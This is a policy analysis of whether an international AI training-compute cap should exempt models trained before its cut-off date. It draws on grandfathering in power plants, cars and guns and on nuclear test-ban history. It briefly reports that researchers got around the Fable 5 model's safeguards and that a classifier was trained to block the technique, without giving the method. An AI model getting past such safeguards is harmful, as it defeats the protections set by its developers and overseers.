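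The agreement itself could make more inference compute available, because it would stop the largest training runs but leave existing chips in place, and their owners would want to use them. An evaluator might test a model with a budget of ten dollars per task just before the cut-off date, and a year later a company with idle chips might be willing to spend a thousand. That wouldn't make the model a hundred times more capable, since each further increase in inference compute tends to add less ability than the one before. But evaluators should still test how a model's score changes as its budget grows, rather than rely on a single result.

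Tools can also change what a finished model can do. Agent software lets a model run programs, search for information, keep notes and correct its mistakes over many hours. Without it, a person has to copy the model's suggestions into another program and report the results back.

At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself. Before Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code, its agent software for programmers, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent. Anthropic also built much stronger models in that period, so the tools can explain only part of these increases.

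The MIRI draft does not limit better tools for existing models. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, and gives prompting as an example. This exclusion is reasonable because a rule that covered every program connected to a model would reach much of the software industry. But it also means an exempt model can become more capable while its owner complies fully with the training limits. The only way to notice is to retest the model periodically with the best tools then available.

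### Making a new model from an old one

A developer can also use an exempt model to train a different one. In distillation, a large model writes answers to many questions, often with its reasoning, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 73 percent of AIME math problems, compared with 47 percent for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

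The draft treats the training of the smaller model like any other run. Its owner may use up to 10^23 FLOP if the smaller model predates the agreement, or up to 10^24 FLOP if it is new. Neither limit counts the large model's training compute. Fine-tuning a model of this size on 800,000 examples would probably take less than 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would have to report it.

Inspectors would have better information about larger runs. The developer must give the Technical Body all the training data before a run above 10^22 FLOP, and the draft counts data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. The Technical Body could therefore ask which model had written the data and decide whether to approve it, although the draft does not require it to do so.

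The smaller model is usually less capable than the large one, at least across a wide range of tasks, so distillation spreads existing capabilities more than it raises the highest level of capability. This spread is still a concern because a company can monitor a powerful hosted model and switch it off, but no one can control an open-weight model that has gained some of the same abilities by training on its answers. The smaller model also costs less to run, so its users can run more copies.

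A developer can enlarge an old model by keeping its parameters and adding new ones, for example by duplicating parts of the network. The developer then trains the larger model so that the copies learn to do different things. This takes much less compute than starting again. The published gains are modest. Nvidia researchers reported in 2024 that they had enlarged a model with 15 billion parameters and trained it on a trillion more tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.3 percent for the original-size model after the same extra training. Leading companies have said little about whether they do this with their largest models.

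It is unclear which limit would apply to an enlarged model. If it is still "an AI created before" the agreement, the developer may use 10^23 FLOP, but if it counts as a new model, the developer may use ten times as much and so would likely prefer that reading. The drafter could prevent the dispute by stating that any model that starts from an exempt model's parameters is subject to the exempt model's limit.

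### Using an exempt model for AI research

After all the changes described so far, the exempt model's capability still depends partly on its training before the cut-off date. AI research is the hardest case because its results are not tied to any one model. If an exempt model discovers a method that halves the compute needed for a given capability, every new model trained under the cap can be stronger. The exempt model would then help cause the jumps in capability that the cap is meant to prevent.

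Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test of this kind of work. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

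A compute cap limits the number of operations, however fast the chips perform them, so faster code does not by itself loosen the cap. It would let a developer finish a permitted run sooner and with fewer chips, which mainly makes a hidden run harder to find. But the model finds faster code by proposing a change, testing it, measuring the effect and repeating, and researchers look for training methods that need fewer operations in much the same way.

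The models are weaker at judging what to try next, though they are improving. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate Claude model that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. Because Anthropic selected only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, this does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than researchers in general. People at Anthropic still choose the problems and decide which results to trust.

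This is already a concern because METR found that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's progress. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to enforce the draft's research ban through whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. They consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. It becomes less feasible if an exempt model can do much of that research. A handful of people could then direct hundreds of copies of the model, leaving far fewer employees who could be interviewed or might report the project.

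Inference is also harder to verify than training, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A large training run keeps thousands of connected chips busy on one job for weeks. But to find banned research, someone would have to read or automatically scan requests to the model, including confidential company and government work unrelated to AI.

Even a complete record of the requests might not settle which ones count as AI development. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the single setting responsible. The work looked like ordinary software maintenance, but it also kept AI development going. The agents that studied how weak models can supervise stronger ones were doing safety research by looking for a better way to train a model. A rule would have to say whether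 it covers such projects.

Companies may also resist giving inspectors the necessary evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR's staff did see that evidence, so confidential inspection is possible, but it would be much harder to arrange for Chinese inspectors to examine an American company.

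A drafter has more options with hosted models. The developer can already see how customers use them and can refuse requests. Inspectors could check the developer's records and its own use of the models. That internal use matters most, because the developer's staff have the skills and the chips to put a discovery into practice. None of this is possible with an open-weight model that somebody runs privately. The best defence in that case is that the open-weight models people have already downloaded are weaker at research than the strongest hosted ones, which will stay true only if nobody publishes the stronger models' weights.

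### Waiting periods

Under a policy that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

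The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build its successor. It also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic can use the model for other work, such as safety research, so the policy restricts one use of an existing model without withdrawing it.

Critics think the wait is much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait postpones it by 126.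 The delays are longer than a single wait because each generation of models has its own wait.

These results come from one forecasting model and depend on its assumptions about how quickly AI research will speed up, but the reason for the small effect is more general. While the newest model waits, researchers keep using the best deployed model, which has already completed its waiting period and is only slightly less capable. Most of the acceleration therefore continues.

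Under a compute cap, every exempt model would soon be in that position. Even with a 90-day wait, a model finished the day before the cut-off date would be available for capabilities research three months later, while the halt might last for decades. A waiting period can slow a series of new models, but a treaty that exempts old ones would have to restrict their use in AI research for as long as the cap lasts.

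## Judging whether the exemption becomes permanent

Supporters of a rollback expect an exemption to outlast the reasons for it. Governments would leave existing models in use because they judged them tolerable on the cut-off date. After some years, people would treat that level of capability as normal, whether or not the judgment had been right. If evaluators then found that one of the models was dangerous, withdrawing it would be much harder than at the start.

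The exemption could become permanent for several reasons. Users and companies may come to depend on exempt models, and the owners will lose money if the exemption ends. Regulators and the public may judge new risks by comparing them with those of models already in use, and the people who later renegotiate the cap may use the exempt models as their starting point. Governments have exempted existing cars, power plants and guns from new rules before, and researchers have studied what happened to them.

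### How users come to depend on a model

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's models in 2026 suggests how heavily an organization can depend on a model it already uses. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk and set out to remove Claude from its classified networks within six months. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing the model itself takes minutes, but staff have to disconnect each system built around it separately, and any replacement needs security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

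The US Defense Department had planned to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August, but did so only around the start of October. It missed the August date because Claude was part of so many systems, as 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering, says in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that users of one military intelligence system much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael was defending his own department's decision, so he had reason to make the change sound easy. Still, dependence on Claude delayed the withdrawal by weeks but did not prevent it.

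The Pentagon could manage this because OpenAI, xAI and Google offered models of similar quality. A rollback at 10^24 FLOP would remove those as well, leaving users with much weaker ones. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, which did not let the official build agents or connect a model to email. That comparison is mostly about tools, but it suggests that people might strongly resist losing a way of working built around a model.

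An American government order took another hosted model offline much faster. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders objected in an open letter, and Fable 5 was back online after 19 days.

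A government can therefore switch off a hosted model within hours, but may struggle to keep it off. A new safeguard probably contributed to the reversal, along with the objections. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

Foreign users have less influence over such decisions, and some want more. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning and had no contractual remedy. They recommend that countries without leading AI companies negotiate guarantees of access. Such guarantees would make an exemption harder to end, because a government could not withdraw a model it later found dangerous without breaking a promise to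 its allies.

### Owners with something to defend

Amendments to the Clean Air Act in the 1970s required new American power plants to install expensive pollution controls but exempted existing ones. Under a programme called New Source Review, an old plant lost its exemption only if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. Hsu (2006) explains that Congress wanted to avoid upsetting the expectations of people who had already invested, and that adding controls to a finished plant costs more than including them in a new one. An AI company that trained its models lawfully could make a similar argument about fairness.

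By 1998 the exemption was saving existing coal plants roughly $9 billion a year, according to Synapse's *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998). Two senators introduced bills that year to end it, one with ten years' notice, but Congress enacted neither (Varadarajan 2003). Varadarajan's *Billboards and Big Utilities* attributed about two-thirds of the country's sulfur dioxide emissions to old sources still operating under more lenient rules.

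Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains why legislators often choose stricter rules for newer items. Existing owners know who they are and can organise. In the 1960s, for example, Californian car owners defeated a requirement to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. Nobody represents the future owners of factories that haven't been built. Established firms also benefit when newcomers face higher costs, which keep competitors out and prices up.

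A training-compute cap would protect the owners of exempt models from competition, because it would forbid anyone to train a rival as large. The owners would therefore have a reason to support the cap on new training, which might help the agreement survive, but an equally strong reason to fight any later attempt to restrict the models they already own.

### Existing models as a yardstick

Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by comparing it with weaker models. The company found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, among others, could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify. Anthropic and several partners are now drafting a scale for how serious a safeguard failure is. One of the scale's four criteria is how much the failure lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow.

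This is a sensible way to judge a single failure, since withdrawing Fable 5 would not have removed an ability that attackers could get elsewhere. But if regulators applied the same reasoning to exempt models, it could keep all of them in use. Suppose 60 exempt models can do something dangerous. The owner of each can truthfully say that withdrawing it would achieve little because the other 59 would remain. A regulator who considers them one at a time would withdraw none, even if withdrawing all 60 would remove the danger.

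The burden of proof could have a similar effect. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the Atlantic Council article proposed requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a public model. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. These protections are reasonable for an ordinary commercial product. But if a treaty's exemption worked the same way, a model would stay in use whenever the evidence was unclear, and evidence about rare, catastrophic risks usually is unclear.

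Capabilities at the level of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, are likely to stay available whatever a treaty says about existing models. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on AISI's 32-step simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models, with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The exemption determines what happens to the hosted models above Kimi K3's level.

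There is much less evidence about how the public would react. Studies of exemptions usually measure prices, pollution or crime, not whether people come to accept a risk because a law exempted it. People may get used to AI models by using them, with or without a treaty.

### Where later negotiators would start

Finke describes a simple way to relax a compute cap, in which governments raise the limit once certain conditions hold. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, such as an established field of alignment research that has been solving its problems for years. Negotiators could use conditions like these to decide when to raise the cap, but not by how much.

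If people have used an exempt model trained with 10^26 FLOP for ten years without a catastrophe, a company can argue that new models trained with that much compute should be legal too. Negotiators would probably take this argument seriously. Scher and colleagues themselves refer to existing models when they explain their choice of 10^24 FLOP, mentioning the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

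By then, though, the same FLOP limit would allow a much stronger model. Suppose research continued slowly during the halt and made training 1.5 times as efficient each year. After ten years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what would have taken about 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP on the cut-off date, or 58 times the compute of the model that set the precedent. Negotiators who wanted to allow only the old model's level of capability would have to compare test results instead of FLOP.

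### Rules that bound only new items

Stavins sets out economists' standard explanation for why such rules keep old equipment in use. In the model, a firm's machine earns a steady net revenue NR each year, but its maintenance cost C rises with age. In a competitive market, the firm replaces it at the age T at which C(T) = NR. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, firms buy fewer of them, so each machine earns more and the old ones stay profitable for longer. For example, suppose maintenance starts at $2 million a year and rises by $400,000 annually. A machine that earns $10 million a year will run for 20 years. If the rule raises its revenue to $12 million, it will run for 25.

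If new machines are also much cleaner, a stricter rule can temporarily increase pollution. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht investigated whether American emission standards for 1981 cars had this effect. He estimated how strongly prices affect new-car sales and the scrapping of old cars, then used a separate estimate of what the standards added to the cost of a car to calculate the effect on total emissions.

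Gruenspecht found that the standards reduced sales of new cars by 2 to 5 percent over five years. People kept older cars longer, so over the first four years carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the new standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Emissions of nitrogen oxides fell throughout. The increases were temporary, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5 percent and hydrocarbons 15 percent below the levels expected without the standards.

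Power plants last much longer than cars. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a panel discussion of a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, describes plants that people in 1970 thought were close to retirement but were still running 45 years later. Hsu reports that only 10 of 263 coal plants retired between 1990 and 2000. Huber (2019) calls the exemption for coal plants the most notorious case of over-generous relief for existing owners.

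Old plants might have lasted a long time without the exemption, so these figures do not show how much it contributed. In a study included in Stavins's survey, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated that environmental regulation had increased the age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. They mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions.

Later research is also mixed. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, asked whether New Source Review made firms keep dirty plants longer, run them more or avoid upgrades that could end their exemption. A later version of the paper, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, reports some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced investment in old plants, but no discernible effect on how the plants operated.

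In *Plant vintages, grandfathering, and environmental policy*, Heutel (2010) modeled when owners scrap a boiler or add pollution controls, fitted the model to data from American power plants, and simulated different policies. Stricter standards for new boilers would have reduced investment in them, as the standard theory predicts. But the standards would not have increased sulfur dioxide emissions, because much of the lost investment would have been in coal boilers, which are dirtier than oil or gas ones. Whether an exemption does harm therefore depends partly on what people would have built without the rule.

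The American assault weapons ban of 1994 is closer to a training-compute cap, because it prohibited new items instead of making them more expensive. It banned certain semiautomatic guns and most magazines holding more than ten rounds, but exempted those already made. At the time, Americans privately owned about 1.5 million of the guns, and about 25 million of the magazines were available. Importers brought in another 4.7 million exempt magazines by 2000.

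*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) used police data to compare gun crime before and after the ban. In six cities, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17 and 72 percent. In the four cities where the study looked at large magazines, criminal use of guns with these magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s. Koper and colleagues think this was probably because so many exempt magazines remained. They expected the ban's full effect to take years longer, but Congress had limited the ban to ten years and let it expire in 2004. The exempt guns and magazines outlasted the ban because their exemption had no end date.

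These cases support the claim that exempt items stay in use for a long time, especially if they are durable and numerous. They give weaker support to the claim that the exemption makes matters worse than no rule at all. Gruenspecht found such an effect for a few years, but Heutel's simulations did not show one. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) concludes that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them. This conclusion supports limiting an exemption but does not rule out having one.

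### Exempt models as scarce assets

AI models differ from cars, power plants and guns in ways that make an exemption for them more likely to last.

| Exempt item | Does it wear out? | Can owners get more of it? | Can buyers lawfully get a better new one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car made before a new standard | Yes | No | Yes, at a higher price |
| Old coal plant | Slowly | Not without risking the exemption | Yes, at a higher price |
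| Large magazine | Slowly | Only by finding or importing old ones | No |
| Hosted AI model | No | Yes, by copying it onto more chips | Not if the cap is below the frontier and holds |

In the economists' model, a firm eventually scraps a machine because maintenance becomes too expensive. An AI model's weights do not wear out, and copying does not degrade them. The chips that run the model do wear out, but the owner can move the weights to new ones. If better chips keep making inference cheaper, the cost of running the model may never exceed the revenue from it.

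Today a model loses most of its value because a better one replaces it, often within a year. A low cap would prevent such replacement for the strongest models, at least if the restrictions on research hold. Their owners would then have a product that customers want and nobody is allowed to build again.

Exempt models would still compete with one another, which would hold down their prices. A higher cap would leave fewer of them, so each could be worth more to its owner, who would then have more reason to defend the exemption.

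Scarcity would also affect what companies do before the agreement starts. Koper and colleagues warn that prices and production of new gun models are likely to rise when Congress discusses extending a ban to them. AI companies would have a similar reason to finish their largest training runs while governments were still negotiating. If the strongest exempt models come from such a rush, they will also be the least tested.

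An exempt model's knowledge goes out of date unless its owner keeps training it or lets it search for current information, and the model might need adapting to new kinds of chips. A smaller new model could be better for questions that depend on recent knowledge, and some customers would switch. The older, larger model would probably keep its advantage longer in difficult reasoning or programming.

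The cap might also block safer successors. Suppose researchers find a much more reliable way to train a model to be honest, but it works only if applied from the start of pre-training. Under the MIRI draft, a company could use the method for a new model of up to 10^24 FLOP if the Technical Body approved it, but could not rebuild its best exempt model that way. People would keep using a model with the flaws of 2026, much as drivers kept older cars when cleaner ones became more expensive.

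The comparison with cars is limited because a new car that meets a stricter standard is cleaner than the one it replaces, while a new frontier model may be both better behaved and more dangerous, since it can do more. Heutel's result fits this case better. If most of the models that a cap prevents would have been riskier than existing ones, losing a few safer successors is acceptable. That loss will grow if safety methods improve greatly during the halt.

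### Exemptions that ended

Legislators can write an end date into an exemption from the start. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required double hulls on new tankers and phased out existing single-hulled tankers by age and size, with the last deadline in 2015. Shipowners had time to order replacements, but AI companies could not train replacements for their models under a low cap. With an end date, the exemption would still lapse unless the model's owner persuaded governments to extend it.

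Governments have also brought exempt items under control later, so organised owners cannot always keep an exemption intact. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and let owners trade allowances to emit. Stavins recommends this approach because it gives the owners of old and new plants the same incentives to reduce pollution. The change came roughly two decades after the original exemption, and Varadarajan's figures from 2003 show that old plants still had some advantages.

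Regulators can end an exemption without withdrawing what it covered. Synapse estimated that holding all American coal plants to the standards for new ones would have cut their sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions by roughly 75 percent while closing few of them. A treaty could similarly require exempt models to meet stricter standards for testing, security or safeguards as these improved. Owners would probably resist this less than having to withdraw their models, because they would still have a product to sell.

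Supporters of an exemption can also reply that it can be permanent if the exempted models' level of capability is tolerable. By MIRI's standard, holding AI capabilities at a safe level for decades would be a success. For example, nobody would have a strong reason to object if GPT-4 were still running in 2046.

This reply is weaker for the newest hosted models, whose safety is much less certain. If governments could easily end an exemption, they could correct a mistake about such a model. But the power plants and the magazines suggest that an exemption without limits would be hard to end, and under a low cap the models most likely to need withdrawing would also be the most valuable to their owners.

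## Judging whether the exemption weakens the agreement

Critics of an exemption also expect it to damage the agreement, even if every exempt model turns out to be harmless. They argue that people may stop believing in the danger if governments leave the largest models running. Countries that have no such models may consider the rule unfair, and companies may doubt that anyone will enforce a limit with so many exceptions.

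Supporters reply that a rollback would do more damage, because the leading states and companies would lose the most from it and there is no agreement without them. They add that governments could not enforce a rollback on open-weight models, so people would break the rule every day. Both sides are predicting how governments and companies would behave, and a century of arms control provides some evidence.

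### Why the exemption could look insincere

To justify a cap, a government has to persuade the public that no company, army or international laboratory knows how to train a much larger model safely. An exemption makes this harder. The argument that the cap is a safety margin for future models may be sound, but many people will notice only that a company that used 100 times the permitted compute is still selling its model.

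The exemption also rewards whoever trained first. Anthropic decided to delay pre-training its next model, which is the kind of caution that supporters of a cap want to encourage. If a cut-off date fell during such a delay, the cautious company would have only its older model, while rivals that had kept training could use their new ones. A developer that expects a cut-off therefore has a reason not to delay training.

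### A developer's choice with 12 months' notice

Suppose governments announce that a cap will take effect in 12 months, and that every model finished by then may stay in use. If a company hurried, it could finish a stronger model in nine months at a cost of $5 billion. The model would bring in an extra $4 billion a year for as long as it remained among the best available. These figures are illustrative. The exemption could give the company a reason to hurry, because it could keep earning money from the model after the cap took effect.

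| What happens | How long the model earns extra revenue | Extra revenue | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and rivals soon overtake the model | 6 months | $2 billion | Loss of $3 billion |
| A cap with an exemption lasts five years | 5 years and 3 months | $21 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
| A cap with a rollback | 3 months | $1 billion | Loss of $4 billion |

Without an agreement, hurrying loses the company money. With one, the exemption makes hurrying very profitable because nobody may train a successor. If p is the probability that the agreement takes effect on time, the expected revenue in billions of dollars is 21p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds the $5 billion cost once p is above about 16 percent. Negotiations could therefore set off a rush even if most people expect them to fail.

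Rivals would do the same calculation. If four companies each finished a new model and shared the extra revenue equally, each would earn $5.25 billion and barely cover its costs. But a company that didn't build one would have to compete against stronger models for five years, so it might build one anyway. All four would also want to do their large-scale reinforcement learning before the cut-off, because the MIRI draft restricts it afterwards.

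### Rushes before earlier cut-off dates

The United States did something similar before a limit on nuclear tests took effect. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It was signed on 3 July 1974, but the limit was to apply only from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months later (*Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists).

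Ernest Graves, an army general who worked on the American nuclear weapons programme at the time, recalled in an oral history that he and his colleagues insisted on 18 months' notice of the coming limit so that they could finish projects that needed larger explosions. They won approval and extra money for an accelerated series of tests above it. They had trouble completing the series in time, but Graves considered it a success overall.

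The test counts are consistent with a rush on both sides. Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet negotiator, reports in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that there were seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973. Edward Ifft, an American negotiator, counts at least 13 American and 24 Soviet tests for 1972 to 1976 in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, although his American figure includes one from 1971. The periods overlap and they used different sources, so Graves's account is better evidence than the numbers.

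A cut-off date can also cause disputes about what was finished in time. When the Washington naval conference opened in November 1921, the United States proposed that the great powers scrap the battleships they were still building. Its list of ships to scrap included the *Mutsu*, which the Japanese navy had commissioned weeks before. Japan insisted that the ship was complete and kept it. In exchange, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, though both scrapped older ships to make room for them.

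A compute cap that exempts existing models could leave unclear which models qualify. Scher and colleagues treat an AI "created before" the agreement enters into force as an existing model, but they don't say how complete it has to be. A company could save a half-trained model the night before and claim the exemption. Any later training would then fall under the stricter post-training limit, so the company would still gain by doing as much training as possible beforehand.

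MIRI's route to an agreement would give developers far more than 12 months' warning. The United States and China would first make voluntary commitments, then notify each other before major training runs, and later negotiate binding limits. These notifications would help each government spot a rush in the other country to train large models before the cap takes effect. They might also encourage a rush, since a government that learned of a rival's enormous training run would not want its own companies to miss the deadline.

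Negotiators can remove most of the incentive to rush by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no country could gain that status by hurrying. In the example above, the company would have to withdraw a model finished after the cut-off date once the agreement began, so it would lose money by rushing.

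However, a past date could force the withdrawal of models that people have come to rely on. If negotiations took two years, companies would release new models in the meantime, and the agreement would then require withdrawing all those above the cap, including many of the best models in use. Longer talks would increase the number of models withdrawn, making the exemption more like a rollback.

### Whether a rollback would prevent agreement

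Both the United States and China would have to sign the MIRI draft before it could take effect. With the cap at 10^24 FLOP, a rollback would require them to give up nearly all their leading models on the first day. Their companies would lose their main products, and their governments would lose systems they use for military and intelligence work.

The history of nuclear test limits shows that the owners of a technology may fight hard against limits even when nobody asks them to give up what they have. Graves remembered an early proposal to set the limit at 50 kilotons. The weapons laboratories objected that this would hold back new designs, and he credits their efforts with tripling the figure. Timerbaev heard from a former American official that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons. The responsible Soviet ministries asked for a yearly quota including one or two explosions above a megaton.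 These disputes were about future tests, and both countries kept every warhead they already had.

Presidents have also had to offer concessions to get limits approved at home. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only after the government promised, among other things, to continue extensive underground testing and to stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Senate then approved it by 80 to 19.

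AI companies may be harder to win over than weapons laboratories, which worked for governments. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) points out that private companies develop most AI and that far more money is involved than in earlier agreements. The market for the ozone-destroying chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. Comparing a yearly market with a company's stock market value overstates the gap, but the gap is still very large.

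If states without a technology demand that its owners give it up, the owners may stay out of the agreement. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined. An AI agreement with a similar result would be useless, because the countries outside it would be the ones able to build superintelligence.

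The leading powers might still agree to withdraw models already above the cap. Governments have scrapped battleships and missiles under treaties. Leaders who thought an existing model might act against them would also have a reason to withdraw it that has no equivalent in nuclear arms control, because most nuclear powers do not believe their own weapons are likely to do so.

Supporters of an exemption have a stronger case for open-weight models. Governments have often left an activity out of a treaty because they could not detect it. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty did not cover underground tests for this reason. A ban on privately held copies of a model would be even harder to check, and the public would soon learn that people were ignoring it.

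The Threshold Test Ban shows how uncertainty about compliance can harm a treaty. Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from vibrations thousands of kilometres away, and their estimates depended on the local rock. Since even the testers could not predict yields exactly, the two governments agreed to tolerate "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year". American newspapers still carried accusations of Soviet cheating for years, and scientists could not settle the matter because their data fitted yields on either side of the limit. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, after new rules allowed measurements at the test sites. A rollback of open-weight models would be harder to verify, because it would involve files on countless private computers rather than a few explosions a year at known places.

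### What happened when treaties kept or cut existing weapons

| Treaty | Existing weapons | What followed | Kind of credibility it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The powers scrapped dozens of large warships | The limits lasted until the end of 1936 | Belief in the danger, and fairness |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states kept their nuclear weapons | Few other states acquired them, but the five still have theirs | Fairness |
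| SALT I, 1972 | Both sides kept their missile launchers | Both added warheads, and large cuts came only in the 1990s | Fairness |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Both sides kept their warheads | Very large tests ended, but a full test ban is still not in force | Belief in the danger, and enforcement |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles | The United States withdrew in 2019 | Enforcement |
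| START I, 1991 | Each side removed more than 4,000 warheads | Later treaties set lower limits | Enforcement |

The Threshold Test Ban is the closest precedent for a training cap with an exemption. It limited what the two countries could develop and did not mention the weapons they already had. Ifft considers it a real constraint, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, it reduced the explosive force of new warheads. Ifft's delegation negotiated the text in five weeks, while talks on banning all tests had gone on for years without success.

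The treaty gives some support to the charge of insincerity. Timerbaev writes that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads and had much less need for the very large tests they gave up. The Soviet Union had made a similar offer in 1958, when it proposed an end to all testing just after completing a major series of its own.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be a large loss for AI developers because it would stop the leading companies from training the stronger models they still want. A government that accepted this loss would give the public good reason to think it took the danger seriously, even if it left existing models in use. The public would have more reason to doubt this if governments waited until their companies had finished the models they most wanted, or set the cap so high that it hardly affected anyone's plans.

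Critics also worried that a partial limit would replace a stricter one. Some campaigners for a complete test ban said that the 150-kiloton limit was so high that it was meaningless, and that governments would find it hard to abandon a threshold once it was in a treaty. The treaty committed both countries to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground tests. They started serious talks in 1977 but never finished them, and a complete ban was not ready for signature until 1996.

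According to the National Academies' history, the 1963 treaty reduced public pressure for a complete test ban by ending atmospheric tests, and governments made little serious effort to negotiate one for the next 14 years. An AI agreement that exempts existing models might likewise leave little public demand for dealing with them. The analogy is uncertain, though, because other obstacles also delayed the complete ban, including arguments about inspections and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

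SALT I, a five-year agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries fitted more warheads to their missiles, so their arsenals grew during the freeze. Similarly, an exempt AI model could become more powerful through better tools and more inference compute while the number of exempt models stayed the same.

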